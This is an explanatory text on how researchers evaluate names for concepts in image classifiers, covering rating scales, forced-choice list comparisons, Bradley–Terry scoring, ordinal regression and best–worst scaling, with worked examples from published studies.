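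In phase 2, eight annotators rated how well five candidate names fitted the lifted words, again from 1 to 5. The candidates were the software's label, two names that people had written in phase 1, and two distractors. One distractor was the label of a nearby concept in the subject classification, and the other was the label of a concept whose name had a similar text vector. When there was no second human name, the team used a generic filler instead. The candidates appeared in random order without their sources, and nobody rated a name they had written. The annotators completed 205 sets of five ratings, covering 34 concepts.

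| Candidate name | Average fit (1–5) | Standard deviation | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software's label | 3.98 | 1.04 | 205 |
| Human name | 3.50 | 1.17 | 402 |
| Distractor with a similar text vector | 2.72 | 1.30 | 205 |
| Distractor from a nearby subject | 2.08 | 1.11 | 205 |
| Generic filler | 1.62 | 1.06 | 8 |

The software's labels scored 2.36 points higher than the filler and 1.26 points higher than the distractor with a similar text vector. The first figure is rough because it rests on only eight ratings. A study that compared the labels only with filler would have made them look far more precise than they are. Even the smaller gap is substantial on a five-point scale, and it is good evidence that raters weren't approving every plausible phrase.

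The software's labels outscored the human names by about half a point. Raters gave 79 per cent of the software's labels a 4 or 5, compared with 63 per cent of the human names. In paired comparisons, the software's label had a 0.62 probability of scoring higher (95 per cent confidence interval 0.58 to 0.66). The lead was 0.22 points for the concepts with the least coherent word lists and over half a point for the others. The team argues that a language model that just made up fluent names would have had much the same lead regardless of how coherent the word lists were.

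This doesn't show that software names concepts better than an expert would. The annotators worked from short word lists, while the language model worked from the clusters of tags. The team also acknowledges that some concepts required expertise that not all the annotators had.

Raters couldn't see the source of a name, but they could see its style, and they may have preferred the software's more polished phrasing. They gave lower scores to the distractors, which were labels from the same library and presumably in much the same style. Style alone therefore can't earn a high score, but it could explain part of the half-point lead over human names. Testing 34 concepts also provides little evidence about any particular one of the other 33,698, and the team calls for further checks by subject or by concept.

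### A set of items for "cliff"

A researcher could build a similar set for a class name such as "cliff". Raters would see the class name, a short definition and one label at a time, with no images, and rate how closely the label is connected to the class name. The definition, such as "a high, very steep face of land", shouldn't mention rock or the sea, because that would give raters some of the connections they are supposed to judge. In the table, the first four labels come from Rao and colleagues' list and the last three are invented.

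| Label | Source | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| rocks | Top concept for "cliff" | Tests one of the model's names |
| canyon | Top concept for "cliff" | Tests a name that a strict filter might remove |
| gibraltar | Top concept for "cliff" | Tests a name that some raters may not know |
| cliffs | Top concept for "cliff" | Shows what a leaked class name scores; reported separately |
| ledge | A person who named something they would expect to see on a cliff | Human reference |
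| marsh | Top concept for another landscape class | Close distractor |
| invoice | Random word from the model's vocabulary | Floor |

Choosing the distractor takes the most thought. "Waterfall" would be unfair because waterfalls often run over cliffs, so raters would be right to rate it highly. "Marsh" is a better choice because it is also a natural landscape, and often lies near the sea, but is low and flat.

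All the labels should be single words in lower case, with nothing to indicate their source, and the person who suggested "ledge" shouldn't rate it. Rao and colleagues put their 24 features in random order, which mixed the two methods they were comparing. Reshuffling the labels for each rater and mixing them with labels for other classes is better still. Otherwise every rater might see "cliffs" just before "rocks", which would make "rocks" look weaker by comparison.

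Suppose "rocks" and "ledge" both average 4.5, "marsh" gets 2 and "invoice" gets 1. Raters then consider the model's name as good as a person's and can tell a good name from a near miss. If "marsh" gets 4 instead, they are probably rating any landscape word highly, and the 4.5 for "rocks" means much less. The average for "gibraltar" should appear with the number of raters who didn't know the word, because a high score from the few who did is little evidence that the name is useful to everyone else.

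## Choosing between two lists of concepts

People who read a model's explanation usually see several concept names at once, so some researchers test whole lists. They show raters two lists for the same class or image and ask which is better. If raters must pick one, the format is called a two-alternative forced choice.

Asking raters to choose between two lists avoids a common problem with rating scales, which is that some raters are stricter than others. One rater may give a decent list 4 out of 5 where a stricter rater gives it 3, but both can still prefer it to the same alternative. Narimanzadeh, Badie-Modiri and colleagues (2023), in *Crowdsourcing subjective annotations using pairwise comparisons reduces bias and error*, describe this as removing the differences between raters' personal thresholds. They simulated raters whose thresholds varied and found that, under most conditions, comparisons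 recovered the average opinion more accurately than a majority vote of three raters who each answered yes or no. They didn't simulate five-point scales, so their result doesn't show that comparisons are also more accurate than ratings. Raters who compare lists can still disagree about what makes one good.

### Lists from people, GPT-4 and ECII

*Concept Induction using LLMs* (Barua, Widmer and Hitzler, 2024) used forced choice to compare concept lists from three sources for 45 pairs of scene categories, such as bakery and apartment building. For each pair, raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw eight photographs from the first category, marked as group A, and eight from the second, marked as group B, but not the category names. They then chose which of two lists better represented what group A had and group B didn't.

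Each list contained seven concepts, though many of the concepts were longer than one word. The sources were:

- People. Three people looked at the photographs and each listed seven to ten concepts. The researchers took the concepts that all three had mentioned, then those that two had mentioned, and filled any remaining places at random from the rest.
- GPT-4, a language model. It received the names of the objects that annotators had tagged in the photographs and had to produce seven concepts that distinguished group A from group B.
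- ECII, a program that searches a large hierarchy of Wikipedia categories for those that fit one set of examples but not another. It received the same object tags, and the researchers took its seven highest-rated concepts.

Neither program saw the photographs, and the lists don't explain a trained model. Widmer, Sarker and colleagues had assembled the photographs and written the human and ECII lists for an earlier study. In *Towards Human-Compatible XAI* (2022), they call the classifier in that experiment hypothetical. The votes therefore concern only the link between names and images.

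Each rater judged 15 scene pairs and made all three comparisons for each. Excluding inattentive raters left 265, so each comparison received 265 × 15 = 3,975 votes. Raters chose the human lists over ECII's by 3,282 votes to 693, and over GPT-4's by 2,762 to 1,213. They chose GPT-4's lists over ECII's by 2,514 to 1,461.

### Turning votes into scores

The Bradley–Terry model converts votes like these into one score for each option. If θᵢ is the score of list i and θⱼ is the score of list j, then:

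P(i beats j) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(θᵢ − θⱼ)))

Two lists with equal scores each have a 50 per cent chance of winning. A lead of 1 raises the chance to 73 per cent, a lead of 2 to 88 per cent, a lead of 3 to 95 per cent and a lead of 4 to 98 per cent.

To fit the model, software looks for the scores that make the observed votes most probable. As Wu, Junker and Niezink (2022), in *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models*, set out, it maximises this sum over every ordered pair of lists:

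sum of Wᵢⱼ × log P(i beats j)

Wᵢⱼ is the number of times raters chose list i over list j. At the maximum, the model predicts exactly as many wins for each list as that list actually had.

Suppose the software starts by giving all three sources a score of 0. The model then predicts that each source wins half of its 7,950 comparisons, or 3,975. The human lists actually won 3,282 + 2,762 = 6,044, GPT-4's won 3,727 and ECII's won 2,154. The software therefore raises the human score, lowers the other two, recalculates the predictions and repeats this until the predicted wins match the actual wins. *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons* (2022) describes the mathematician Ernst Zermelo's original procedure for doing this and a faster one that reaches the same answer.

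The votes determine only the differences between scores, since adding 10 to all three would leave every prediction unchanged. To get a single set of scores, Barua and colleagues fixed ECII's at 0 and measured the other two relative to it. Fitting the model to the pooled votes then gives 1.47 for the human lists and 0.59 for GPT-4's.

Another common rule makes the scores add up to zero. The same votes then give 0.78 for people, −0.10 for GPT-4 and −0.69 for ECII. GPT-4's negative score means only that its lists are slightly below the average of these three sources, not that they are bad. Wu and colleagues recommend this rule because a poorly chosen reference option can make all the other scores look more uncertain than necessary.

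The fitted scores reproduce the pooled votes fairly well:

| Comparison | Difference in score | Predicted share | Observed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| People over ECII | 1.47 | 81.4% | 82.6% |
| People over GPT-4 | 0.88 | 70.7% | 69.5% |
| GPT-4 over ECII | 0.59 | 64.4% | 63.2% |

Each prediction is off by 1.2 percentage points. The errors are equal because the totals have to match, so if the model predicts too few wins for people over ECII, it must predict the same number of extra wins for them over GPT-4. The predictions are off because the three votes don't quite fit on one scale. Taken separately, the human–GPT-4 and GPT-4–ECII votes imply leads that add up to 1.37, while the direct vote between people and ECII implies a lead of 1.56, and the fitted value of 1.47 falls between the two.

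With only three lists, all compared equally often, the model adds little to the raw percentages, and counting wins would give the same order. It is more useful with many lists. Ten lists make 45 possible pairs, and the model can rank two lists that no rater compared directly, as long as other comparisons connect them.

### Why the published averages are higher

Barua and colleagues fitted the model separately to each of the 45 scene pairs, instead of pooling the votes, and averaged the results. The averages were 1.77 for people and 0.72 for GPT-4 (0.73 if calculated from the rounded scores in their table). Pooling the same votes gives lower scores, 1.47 for people and 0.59 for GPT-4.

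The difference arises because scores rise faster than percentages as a vote approaches unanimity. Going from 50 to 73 per cent adds 1 to a list's score, and so does going from 95 to 98 per cent. A few very one-sided scene pairs can therefore raise the average score a lot but have only a limited effect on the pooled percentage. The human list scored 4.46 for creek and basement and 0.24 for dining room and kitchen. These scores average 2.35, but pooling the votes from both pairs before fitting gives about 1.49.

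Both methods are acceptable. The average gives each scene pair's score equal weight, while the pooled score summarises all the votes together. But converting the average back into a percentage is misleading. A lead of 1.77 would imply that raters chose the human lists over ECII's 85 per cent of the time, when they did so 83 per cent.

Fixing ECII at 0 also affected the significance tests. Barua and colleagues used an analysis of variance, which compares the differences between groups with the spread inside them. ECII's 45 scores are all 0 by convention, so they have no spread. If the researchers had fixed GPT-4 at 0 instead, the same votes would have given a different test result. The exact test statistics therefore mean little, though the large majorities leave little doubt about the overall order of the three sources.

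### Scene pairs that went the other way

The overall order has many exceptions. GPT-4's list beat the human list in eight of the 45 scene pairs and tied with it in one. Some of these wins were tiny, such as 46 votes to 45 for bookstore and child's room. GPT-4's list lost to ECII's in 12 pairs and tied with it in two. In one pair, poolroom and driveway, raters preferred ECII's list to both of the others and GPT-4's list to the human one.

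These counts come from the direct votes, and the fitted scores occasionally rank the lists differently. For dining room and kitchen, the human list beat GPT-4's by 44 votes to 42, but GPT-4's has the higher score, 0.33 against 0.24. The scores also depend on how each list did against ECII's, which GPT-4's beat by 53 to 33 and the human list by only 45 to 41. Counting by scores would give GPT-4 nine wins over the human lists instead of eight.

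Barua and colleagues print the full lists for one scene pair of each kind.

| | Bakery and apartment building | Beauty salon and forest path |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's list | bakery shop, pastry display, bread shelf, indoor scene, cake counter, bread basket, food showcase | interior decor, furniture, lighting fixtures, home appliances, building structures, personal care items, public transport |
| Human list | bake, bakery, bread, indoor, product, store, woman | business, chair, indoor, light fixture, mirror, salon, sink |
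| ECII's list | basket, bread, cake, ceiling, floor, person, wall | ceiling, floor, hair dryer, mirror, sink, swivel chair, wall |
| GPT-4 against people | 63–21 | 19–69 |
| GPT-4 against ECII | 72–12 | 22–66 |

They suggest that GPT-4's bakery list did well because it describes the scene more fully, while "woman" adds little to the human list and ECII names only objects. For the beauty salon, they point to "public transport", which is wrong. GPT-4 may have inferred it from object tags such as "streetcar" and "trolley car".

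Both explanations are plausible, but the votes can't confirm them because raters judged whole lists. In the second pair, GPT-4 may have lost just as many votes because of other items. "Furniture" and "building structures" fit almost any room, whereas "hair dryer" and "swivel chair" suggest a salon. Researchers could test this by removing "public transport" from the list and showing the shortened list to new raters.

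The results also depend on group B. "Ceiling" and "wall" are correct answers when group B shows a forest path, because a salon has them and a path doesn't. They wouldn't have distinguished the salon from a dentist's office. Few people would call "ceiling" closely related to "beauty salon" in either case, so a list can win this comparison with concept names that would rate poorly in a survey about class names.

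### The same lists with a different zero

The earlier experiment by Widmer and colleagues shows how much the reference option matters. They used the same 45 scene pairs, question format, and human and ECII lists, but their third list was semi-random instead of coming from GPT-4. They made it by shuffling the photographs from both categories into two new groups and running ECII on those. The resulting concepts matched things in the photographs but did not, on average, separate group A from group B, which makes them harder to beat than random words.

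The 296 raters left after exclusions chose the human lists over ECII's by 3,856 votes to 580, the human lists over the semi-random ones by 4,287 to 153, and ECII's over the semi-random ones by 3,862 to 578. However, raters preferred the semi-random list to ECII's in four of the 45 scene pairs, including valley and yard, where the vote was 74 to 24.

Widmer and colleagues fixed the score of the semi-random lists at 0 and reported average scores of 5.32 for the human lists and 3.08 for ECII's. The same human lists averaged 1.77 in the second study because it compared them with better lists. Only the gap between people and ECII is comparable across the two studies, and it was 2.24 in the first and 1.77 in the second.

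The averages of 5.32 and 3.08 have another problem. For garage and hallway, the semi-random list lost all 99 of its comparisons with the human list and all 99 with ECII's. The two winning lists received scores of 28.74 and 27.86, while no other score in the study exceeded 8. A list that never wins has no best-fitting score, because lowering its score always makes the votes slightly more probable, so the software stops at some arbitrary large number. Butler, in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, calls this a drawback of the model and gives a procedure for detecting it. According to Wu and colleagues, it cannot happen if, however one divides the options into two groups, each group has at least one win over the other.

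Without garage and hallway, the averages fall to about 4.8 and 2.5. The difference between 28.74 and 27.86 is still meaningful because it corresponds to the human list beating ECII's by 70 votes to 29. Researchers can leave such a pair out of the average and report it separately, or use a version of the fitting procedure that treats extreme scores as unlikely from the start.

### Choosing one explanation out of four

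Researchers can also offer more than two options. *Automatic Concept Extraction for Concept Bottleneck-based Video Classification* (Jeyakumar, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) built concept bottleneck models for short videos, such as baseball clips that show a strike or a foul. The concepts came from people's explanations of why a video deserved its label. Software extracted phrases such as "the batter did not swing", grouped those with the same meaning and kept the ones most informative about the label.

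Raters saw a video with its classification and chose the best explanation from four options in random order. Two came from the bottleneck models, one with an attention component that scores each concept's importance and one without. The third used single words as concepts, and the fourth was a random set of two to five frequent concepts. For the baseball videos, the model with attention received 68 per cent of the choices, the model without it 20 per cent, and the other two options 12 per cent together. For a collection of everyday videos, the shares were 57, 28 and 15 per cent.

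Random guessing would have given each option 25 per cent, so the preference is clear. But the two weakest options were easy to beat. A single word such as "batter" describes a strike much less fully than a phrase about what the batter did, so part of the advantage may come simply from using phrases. The fairest comparison is between the two bottleneck models, since both used the same set of phrases.

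The Bradley–Terry model can be extended to this format. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, describe the Plackett–Luce model, in which the chance of choosing an option is proportional to exp(θ):

P(i chosen) = exp(θᵢ) ÷ (sum of exp(θ) over all the options)

This model assumes that the ratio between two options stays the same whatever else is on offer. For the baseball videos the ratio was 68 to 20, so if raters had seen only the two bottleneck models, 77 per cent should have chosen the one with attention. Fang and colleagues note that critics find this assumption too restrictive. It is doubtful here because the two bottleneck models probably produced similar explanations and competed for the same raters. If researchers removed the one without attention, most of its votes might go to the other bottleneck model, whereas under the assumption all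 three remaining options would gain votes in proportion to their existing shares. Asking raters to compare only two options avoids this problem.

Picking one option from four also doesn't show how respondents would rank the other three, so the word-level explanation could have been the second choice or the last for almost everyone.

### Problems with preferences, and remedies

A preference for one list over another doesn't show whether either is good. A list of "gibraltar" and "montserrat" might win nine votes out of ten against random words and still be of little use to someone who wants to know why a model predicted "cliff". In the poolroom and driveway pair, raters may have thought ECII's list was good, or only that it was better than the alternative.

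One remedy is to offer more answers. In *CBX-Bench* (2026), raters see an image, its correct class, and the predictions of two concept bottleneck models with the top five concepts for each. They can prefer either explanation or answer "equally good" or "equally bad". The last two answers give some information about the level of quality, but a preference for one explanation still doesn't show whether the rater thinks it is good. The researchers merge "equally good" and "equally bad" into a single "tie" when they measure agreement. It would be better to report them separately as well.

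Asking about each list separately can show whether it is good, not just whether people prefer it to another. *Conceptualizing Embeddings* (2026) combines a preference study with one in which 22 participants saw an image and six concepts and selected every concept they considered relevant. If they select none, the list is bad, even if people would prefer it to another list. In a second experiment, Widmer and colleagues used a task with a correct answer. They trained a classifier, sorted its photographs into groups such as correct and mistaken detections of a kitchen, and asked 100 people to match a list to the right group. They measured success by discriminability, which is 0 for guessing, and found values between 1.68 and 2.06 for ECII's lists and above 3 for the human ones. ECII's lists were worse than the human lists but still helped people tell the groups apart, which a preference for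 the human lists could not have shown.

Forced choice also hides ties. For bridge and auditorium, the human list and GPT-4's list each received 45 votes, which could mean that raters were indifferent or that they had strong but opposite preferences. Narimanzadeh and colleagues include indifference in their simulation by assuming that a rater can't reliably order two items that differ by less than a certain amount. An "equal" option would help distinguish the two cases, and the preference study in *Conceptualizing Embeddings* has one. Its 23 participants compared two lists of five concepts for an image on a five-point scale from strongly preferring A to strongly preferring B, with equal preference in the middle.

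Researchers then have to decide how to count ties. Suppose 30 raters choose list A, 10 choose list B and 60 call them equal. If the researchers drop the ties, A wins 75 per cent of the votes. If they count each tie as half a vote for each list, A gets 60 per cent. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) examines this choice with data from Chatbot Arena, where people compare the answers of two language models. Ties were most common between the most closely matched models, at a median rate of 21 per cent, and including them made the small margins even smaller. Dropping ties therefore tends to exaggerate the differences that are already doubtful.

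*Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation* (2025) also reports that Bradley–Terry rankings did poorly when a large share of comparisons ended in draws. Fang and colleagues list several versions of the model that treat a tie as a third outcome. Whichever version researchers use, they should publish the raw counts of wins for each list and of ties, because "30, 10 and 60" is more informative than any one score.

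A list may also win because of its style. In the bakery example, GPT-4 used 14 words for its seven concepts, while the human list used seven words. For supermarket and restaurant, GPT-4's list again had almost twice as many words, and it won by 59 votes to 24. It also included the category name "supermarket", which the human list did not. The human lists were in roughly alphabetical order, while GPT-4's began with "supermarket" and "bakery shop", the terms that best identify the scene. Length can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4's beauty salon list also had 14 words and lost heavily. But the votes don't show how much GPT-4 gained from its longer phrases and better opening words.

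Researchers can reduce such differences between the lists before the survey starts, as Widmer and colleagues did in their second experiment. They had noticed that ECII's concepts were more abstract than people's, so they removed those that scored below 3.5 on a published measure of concreteness. Putting each list's concepts in random order would reduce differences in their opening words.

Alternatively, researchers can include length in the Bradley–Terry model, using the kind of extension that Fang and colleagues describe for other characteristics of the options. If Lᵢ is the number of words in list i, then:

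log-odds that i beats j = θᵢ − θⱼ + b(Lᵢ − Lⱼ)

The value of b measures how much each extra word helps. A similar term can measure any advantage of appearing on the left of the screen, although switching the sides at random is easier. The correction for length works only if length varies within each source. If GPT-4 always wrote 14 words and people always wrote seven, the model couldn't separate a preference for GPT-4's lists from a preference for long lists. The correction can also remove a real advantage when the extra words add precision, as in "steep rock face" rather than "rock".

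The Bradley–Terry model assumes that the options have a single order, but raters' preferences may not fit one. Suppose a third of raters rank three lists in the order A, B, C, another third in the order B, C, A, and the rest in the order C, A, B. Two thirds of raters then prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A. The model gives all three lists the same score and predicts an even split in every comparison, which is off by about 17 percentage points each time.

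No such cycle appears in the majority votes for any of the 45 scene pairs in either study, so a single order for each scene pair seems reasonable. A single order for all the pairs does not seem reasonable, because the results vary too much between them. The pooled scores predict that GPT-4's list gets 64 per cent of the votes against ECII's, but it got 12 per cent for hotel room and cockpit and 94 per cent for supermarket and restaurant. Researchers should therefore publish the votes for each scene pair, as both studies did, and check what the failures have in common before recommending one source over another.

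Raters may also disagree because some prefer a list that names the scene and others prefer one that names the visible objects. Fang and colleagues describe mixture models, which estimate separate scores for several hidden groups of raters, but warn that these models are very difficult to analyse. Asking about one quality at a time is usually easier. For example, a survey can ask which list better matches the photographs, and then which better distinguishes a cliff from a beach.

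## Rating scales and best–worst choices

A vote between two lists doesn't show whether either list is good. To find out, many researchers ask people to rate each name on a Likert-style scale, which offers a few ordered answers. Raters typically read a statement such as "'rocks' accurately describes these images" and answer from 1 ("strongly disagree") through 3 ("neither agree nor disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). The researchers then average the numbers.

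### What the average assumes

The answers on a rating scale only have an order, but an average treats the steps between them as equal, so moving one rater from 1 to 2 raises a name's score as much as moving another from 4 to 5. Syiem and Velloso (2026), in *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions*, point out that researchers could relabel five answers as A to E, or as 1, 2, 7, 16 and 41, without losing any information. Using the second set of labels would change the averages.

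Suppose 40 raters judge how closely two names are connected with "cliff", and give these invented answers:

| Name | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| canyon | 0 | 5 | 30 | 5 | 0 | 3.0 |
| gibraltar | 15 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 15 | 3.0 |

The two averages don't show that most raters give "canyon" a middling rating, while "gibraltar" gets a mix of high and low ratings, perhaps depending on whether raters know the rock. A short definition might raise the ratings for "gibraltar" but would do little for "canyon".

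The tie also depends on how the answers are numbered. With 1, 2, 7, 16 and 41, "gibraltar" beats "canyon" by 17.8 to 7.5. If the large steps are at the bottom instead, as in 1, 26, 35, 40 and 41, "canyon" wins by 34.5 to 24.2. Both numberings are extreme, but they keep the answers in order.

Researchers can check for this problem by counting how many raters gave each name at least a 2, at least a 3, and so on. If one name has the larger share at every cut-off, it has the higher average under any numbering that keeps the answers in order. Neither name does here, because 45 per cent of raters gave "gibraltar" at least a 4, against 12.5 per cent for "canyon", but only 55 per cent gave "gibraltar" at least a 3, against 87.5 per cent for "canyon".

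Differences in how strict raters are can also distort averages, especially when raters judge different names. Suppose a strict rater would give "rocks" a 4 and "marsh" a 2, while a lenient rater would give them 5 and 4. If the strict rater sees only "rocks" and the lenient one only "marsh", both names get a 4, even though both raters would score "rocks" higher. This can easily happen in online surveys, where each rater usually judges only some of the items.

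According to Syiem and Velloso, researchers have argued about such averages for nearly a century. Most now agree that answers to a single question shouldn't be analysed as if the steps were equal, but they still disagree about totals over several questions. Even so, when Syiem and Velloso examined 94 papers from a 2024 conference on human–computer interaction, they found that 84 of 309 comparisons between two groups used t tests, which compare averages. Only ten analyses in the sample used the kind of model they recommend. Liddell and Kruschke (2018), in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, had searched three psychology journals and found that every article they examined treated the answers as ordinary numbers.

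### Ordinal regression

Ordinal regression uses the order of the answers without assuming equal steps. One common version, the cumulative model, assumes that each rater has an opinion somewhere along a continuous line. Thresholds divide the line into the available answers, and software estimates their positions from the data. Bürkner and Vuorre (2019) give this formula for the probability of answer k:

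P(answer k) = Φ(τₖ − η) − Φ(τₖ₋₁ − η)

Here η is the average opinion of the name, τₖ is the threshold at the upper end of answer k, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. Suppose an answer of 3 covers opinions between −1 and 1. If the average opinion is 0, the formula gives 0.84 − 0.16 = 0.68, so 68 per cent of raters answer 3 and 16 per cent answer 4 or 5. If the average opinion is 1, 48 per cent answer 3 and 50 per cent answer 4 or 5.

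The model can include a term for each rater that shifts all of that rater's opinions up or down. This corrects for differences in strictness, provided that different raters judge enough of the same names. Statisticians call this version a cumulative link mixed model.

Liddell and Kruschke show that treating ratings as ordinary numbers can produce false differences, hide real ones and reverse the order of two groups. They also show that averaging several questions doesn't prevent these errors. Bürkner and Vuorre, who summarise the argument, attribute the errors to unequal steps between ratings, answers that cluster at one end of the scale, and opinions that vary more in one group than in another.

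An invented example shows how a reversal can happen. Suppose 100 raters judge each of two names:

| Name | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| rocks | 0 | 0 | 1 | 33 | 66 | 4.65 |
| gibraltar | 4 | 7 | 12 | 17 | 60 | 4.22 |

With thresholds at 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5, a cumulative model matches both rows to within one percentage point if opinions of "rocks" average 4.7 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and those of "gibraltar" average 5.0 with a standard deviation of 2. "Gibraltar" now comes first because, under the model, many of its supporters would have rated it far above 5 if the scale had allowed it.

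That inference assumes that opinions follow a bell curve, and nobody can check the part of the curve beyond the end of the scale. "Rocks" has more 5s and far fewer low ratings, so it is still the safer name to show people. A simpler cumulative model, which assumes the same spread for both names, would also rank "rocks" first. A reversal like this is a good reason to publish the full counts, but not to choose "gibraltar".

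In a survey of concept names, ordinal regression is most likely to change a conclusion when the gap between names' ratings is small, when most ratings are near one end of the scale, or when different raters judged different names. It probably matters much less when the gap is a whole point and the names' ratings have similar spreads.

Rank tests are a simpler alternative. They replace the ratings with their order, which avoids assuming equal steps but makes real differences harder to detect. Syiem and Velloso warn that the popular Wilcoxon signed-rank test still relies on the size of the steps, because it subtracts one rating from another before ranking the differences.

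### The CLIP-Dissect studies

Oikarinen and Weng used two different scales to test CLIP-Dissect, the automatic naming method that Rao and colleagues used for comparison. The method assigns a common English word to each neuron, which is one of the features that an image classifier computes internally. *CLIP-Dissect* (2022) showed evaluators the word and the ten images that activated the neuron most, but no class name.

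In a small study, two evaluators judged 500 neurons by answering "yes", "maybe" or "no" to whether the word matched the images. Oikarinen and Weng counted these answers as 1, 0.5 and 0, which gave an average of 0.655. They note that an average of 0.5 could mean that every word fits moderately well, or that half fit fully and the rest don't fit at all.

They later ran a larger study on Amazon Mechanical Turk with a scale from 1 to 5. It covered 200 random neurons in each of five layers of two classifiers, or every neuron in layers with fewer than 200. Three raters judged each neuron. The average rating was 3.57, between "neither agree nor disagree" and "agree". Ratings were highest in the earliest layer, where neurons often respond to simple things such as colours.

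As a check, Oikarinen and Weng labeled ten neurons in each layer with random words from the vocabulary. These words had an average rating of 2.61, which is high for words with no connection to the images. They take this as a sign of noise in the ratings. Someone who clicks at random averages 3, so careless answers raise the scores of bad names and lower those of good ones.

Noise of this kind also makes differences look smaller. For one of the classifiers, the layer averages ranged from 0.41 to 0.805 in the small study, about 40 per cent of the scale, but only from 3.33 to 3.83 in the crowd study, 12.5 per cent of the scale. Noise may not be the whole explanation, because the studies also used different answer options and samples of neurons. But a half-point difference between crowd averages can reflect a larger difference in quality than it seems to.

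### Ratings and choices for the same names

In *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models*, Bai, Iyer and colleagues (2024) tested Describe-and-Dissect by asking raters for both a rating and a choice. The method captions the images that most activate a neuron and uses a language model to summarise what the captions share. It then generates new images from the candidate names and checks how strongly those images activate the neuron.

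For each neuron, raters saw ten activating images and four names, each from a different method, but no class name. They rated from 1 to 5 whether each name accurately described most of the images, then chose the best name. The study covered 200 neurons in each of four layers of a classifier trained on ImageNet, and 50 in each of four layers of one trained on Places365. Three raters judged each neuron, giving 3,000 responses.

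| Method | ImageNet: average rating | ImageNet: chosen as best | Places365: average rating | Places365: chosen as best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describe-and-Dissect | 4.15 | 50.9% | 4.14 | 54.7% |
| CLIP-Dissect | 3.67 | 23.1% | 3.52 | 19.4% |
| MILAN | 3.21 | 13.3% | 3.14 | 13.3% |
| Network Dissection | 3.14 | 12.7% | 3.33 | 12.6% |

Describe-and-Dissect came first in both formats, but its lead looks larger in the choices than in the ratings. On ImageNet, raters chose it more than twice as often as CLIP-Dissect but rated it only about half a point higher on average. This can happen because a choice counts a slight preference as much as a strong one. If raters always gave one method a 5 and another a 4, the first would win every vote even though they approved of both. The ratings also show that even the weakest methods averaged slightly above the neutral point.

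For the Places365 classifier, the two formats rank the bottom two methods in opposite orders. Network Dissection has the higher average rating, but MILAN received slightly more votes. This can happen when a method's names are occasionally excellent but often poor, because the excellent names win votes and the vote count doesn't reflect how bad the others are. Oikarinen and Weng found that MILAN was sometimes very accurate but often too generic or wrong. However, the difference in votes is only about three responses, so it may be due to chance.

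The table can't show how often an individual rater's two answers agreed. Bai and colleagues discarded the 27 per cent of responses in which the name chosen as best wasn't among those the rater had scored highest, and based the results on the remaining 2,187. Some raters whose answers conflicted were probably careless, but others may have changed their minds after comparing the four names directly.

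The filter doesn't catch every careless rater either. Someone who rated each name at random, with all five ratings equally likely, and then chose a name at random would pass 36 per cent of the time. Someone who gave all four names the same rating would always pass.

A method's average rating can vary between studies. Bai and colleagues also report two smaller studies of the same ImageNet classifier, in which their method's names averaged 3.97 and 3.93 instead of 4.15. CLIP-Dissect's names averaged 3.67 here, but about 3.44 for the same four layers in Oikarinen and Weng's crowd study. The studies differed in their neurons, raters, exclusion rules and the other names shown on the page. A difference of 0.2 between studies is therefore weak evidence that one method is better than another. Differences within a study are more trustworthy, because the same raters judge every method on the same neurons.

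Both research teams showed raters only the images that activate a neuron most. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025), a framework for such tests, describes this as perhaps the most common approach. The resulting score is much like groundability, and a name that is too broad can score well. For example, "animal" fits all the top images of a neuron that responds only to dogs. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (2025) tries to correct this by estimating whether a name describes the neuron's behaviour across all inputs, including those that barely activate it.

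### How best–worst scaling works

Rating scales are especially awkward when a survey has to rank hundreds of names, because many names get almost the same average and raters may not stick to one standard. In *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017) had people rate how positive or negative words and phrases were on a nine-point scale. They showed 180 of the terms to the same workers twice, from a few minutes to a few days apart. The workers changed their rating in 37 per cent of cases, by an average of 1.27 points.

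Best–worst scaling replaces rating scales with comparisons. Raters see a small set of items, usually four, and choose the best and the worst. Suppose the set is "rocks", "canyon", "marsh" and "invoice", and a rater chooses "rocks" as the most closely connected with "cliff" and "invoice" as the least. "Rocks" then ranks above the other three, and "canyon" and "marsh" both rank above "invoice". These two choices settle five of the six possible comparisons, leaving only the one between "canyon" and "marsh".

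A simple count turns the choices into a score:

score = (times chosen as best − times chosen as worst) ÷ times shown

An item scores 1 if raters always choose it as best and −1 if they always choose it as worst. Researchers could instead fit a model from the Bradley–Terry family, but Kiritchenko and Mohammad note that simple counting has produced results similar to those of more sophisticated models.

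Here is a small invented survey with six names for "cliff". Six raters each judge one set, and every name appears in four sets.

| Names shown | Best | Worst |
|---|---|---|
| beach, gibraltar, marsh, invoice | gibraltar | invoice |
| rocks, gibraltar, marsh, invoice | rocks | invoice |
| rocks, canyon, marsh, invoice | rocks | invoice |
| rocks, canyon, beach, invoice | rocks | invoice |
| rocks, canyon, beach, gibraltar | rocks | gibraltar |
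| canyon, beach, gibraltar, marsh | canyon | marsh |

"Rocks" was best all four times, so its score is (4 − 0) ÷ 4 = 1. "Canyon" was best once and never worst, which gives 0.25. "Marsh" gets −0.25 and "invoice" gets −1.

"Beach" and "gibraltar" both score 0, but nobody chose "beach" as either best or worst, while one rater chose "gibraltar" as best and another chose it as worst. The score hides this disagreement, just as an average rating does, so researchers should also publish the counts of best and worst choices.

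The six scores add up to zero, as they always do when every name appears equally often, because each set adds one "best" and one "worst". They rank the names but don't show whether any of them is good enough to use, and votes between two lists have the same limit.

Best–worst scaling needs far fewer questions than comparing every pair, which would take 4,950 comparisons for 100 names. Kiritchenko and Mohammad put the usual number of best–worst sets at 1.5 to 2 times the number of items, so 150 to 200 sets would be enough, with several raters for each. With 200 sets of four, each name appears eight times, usually next to different names.

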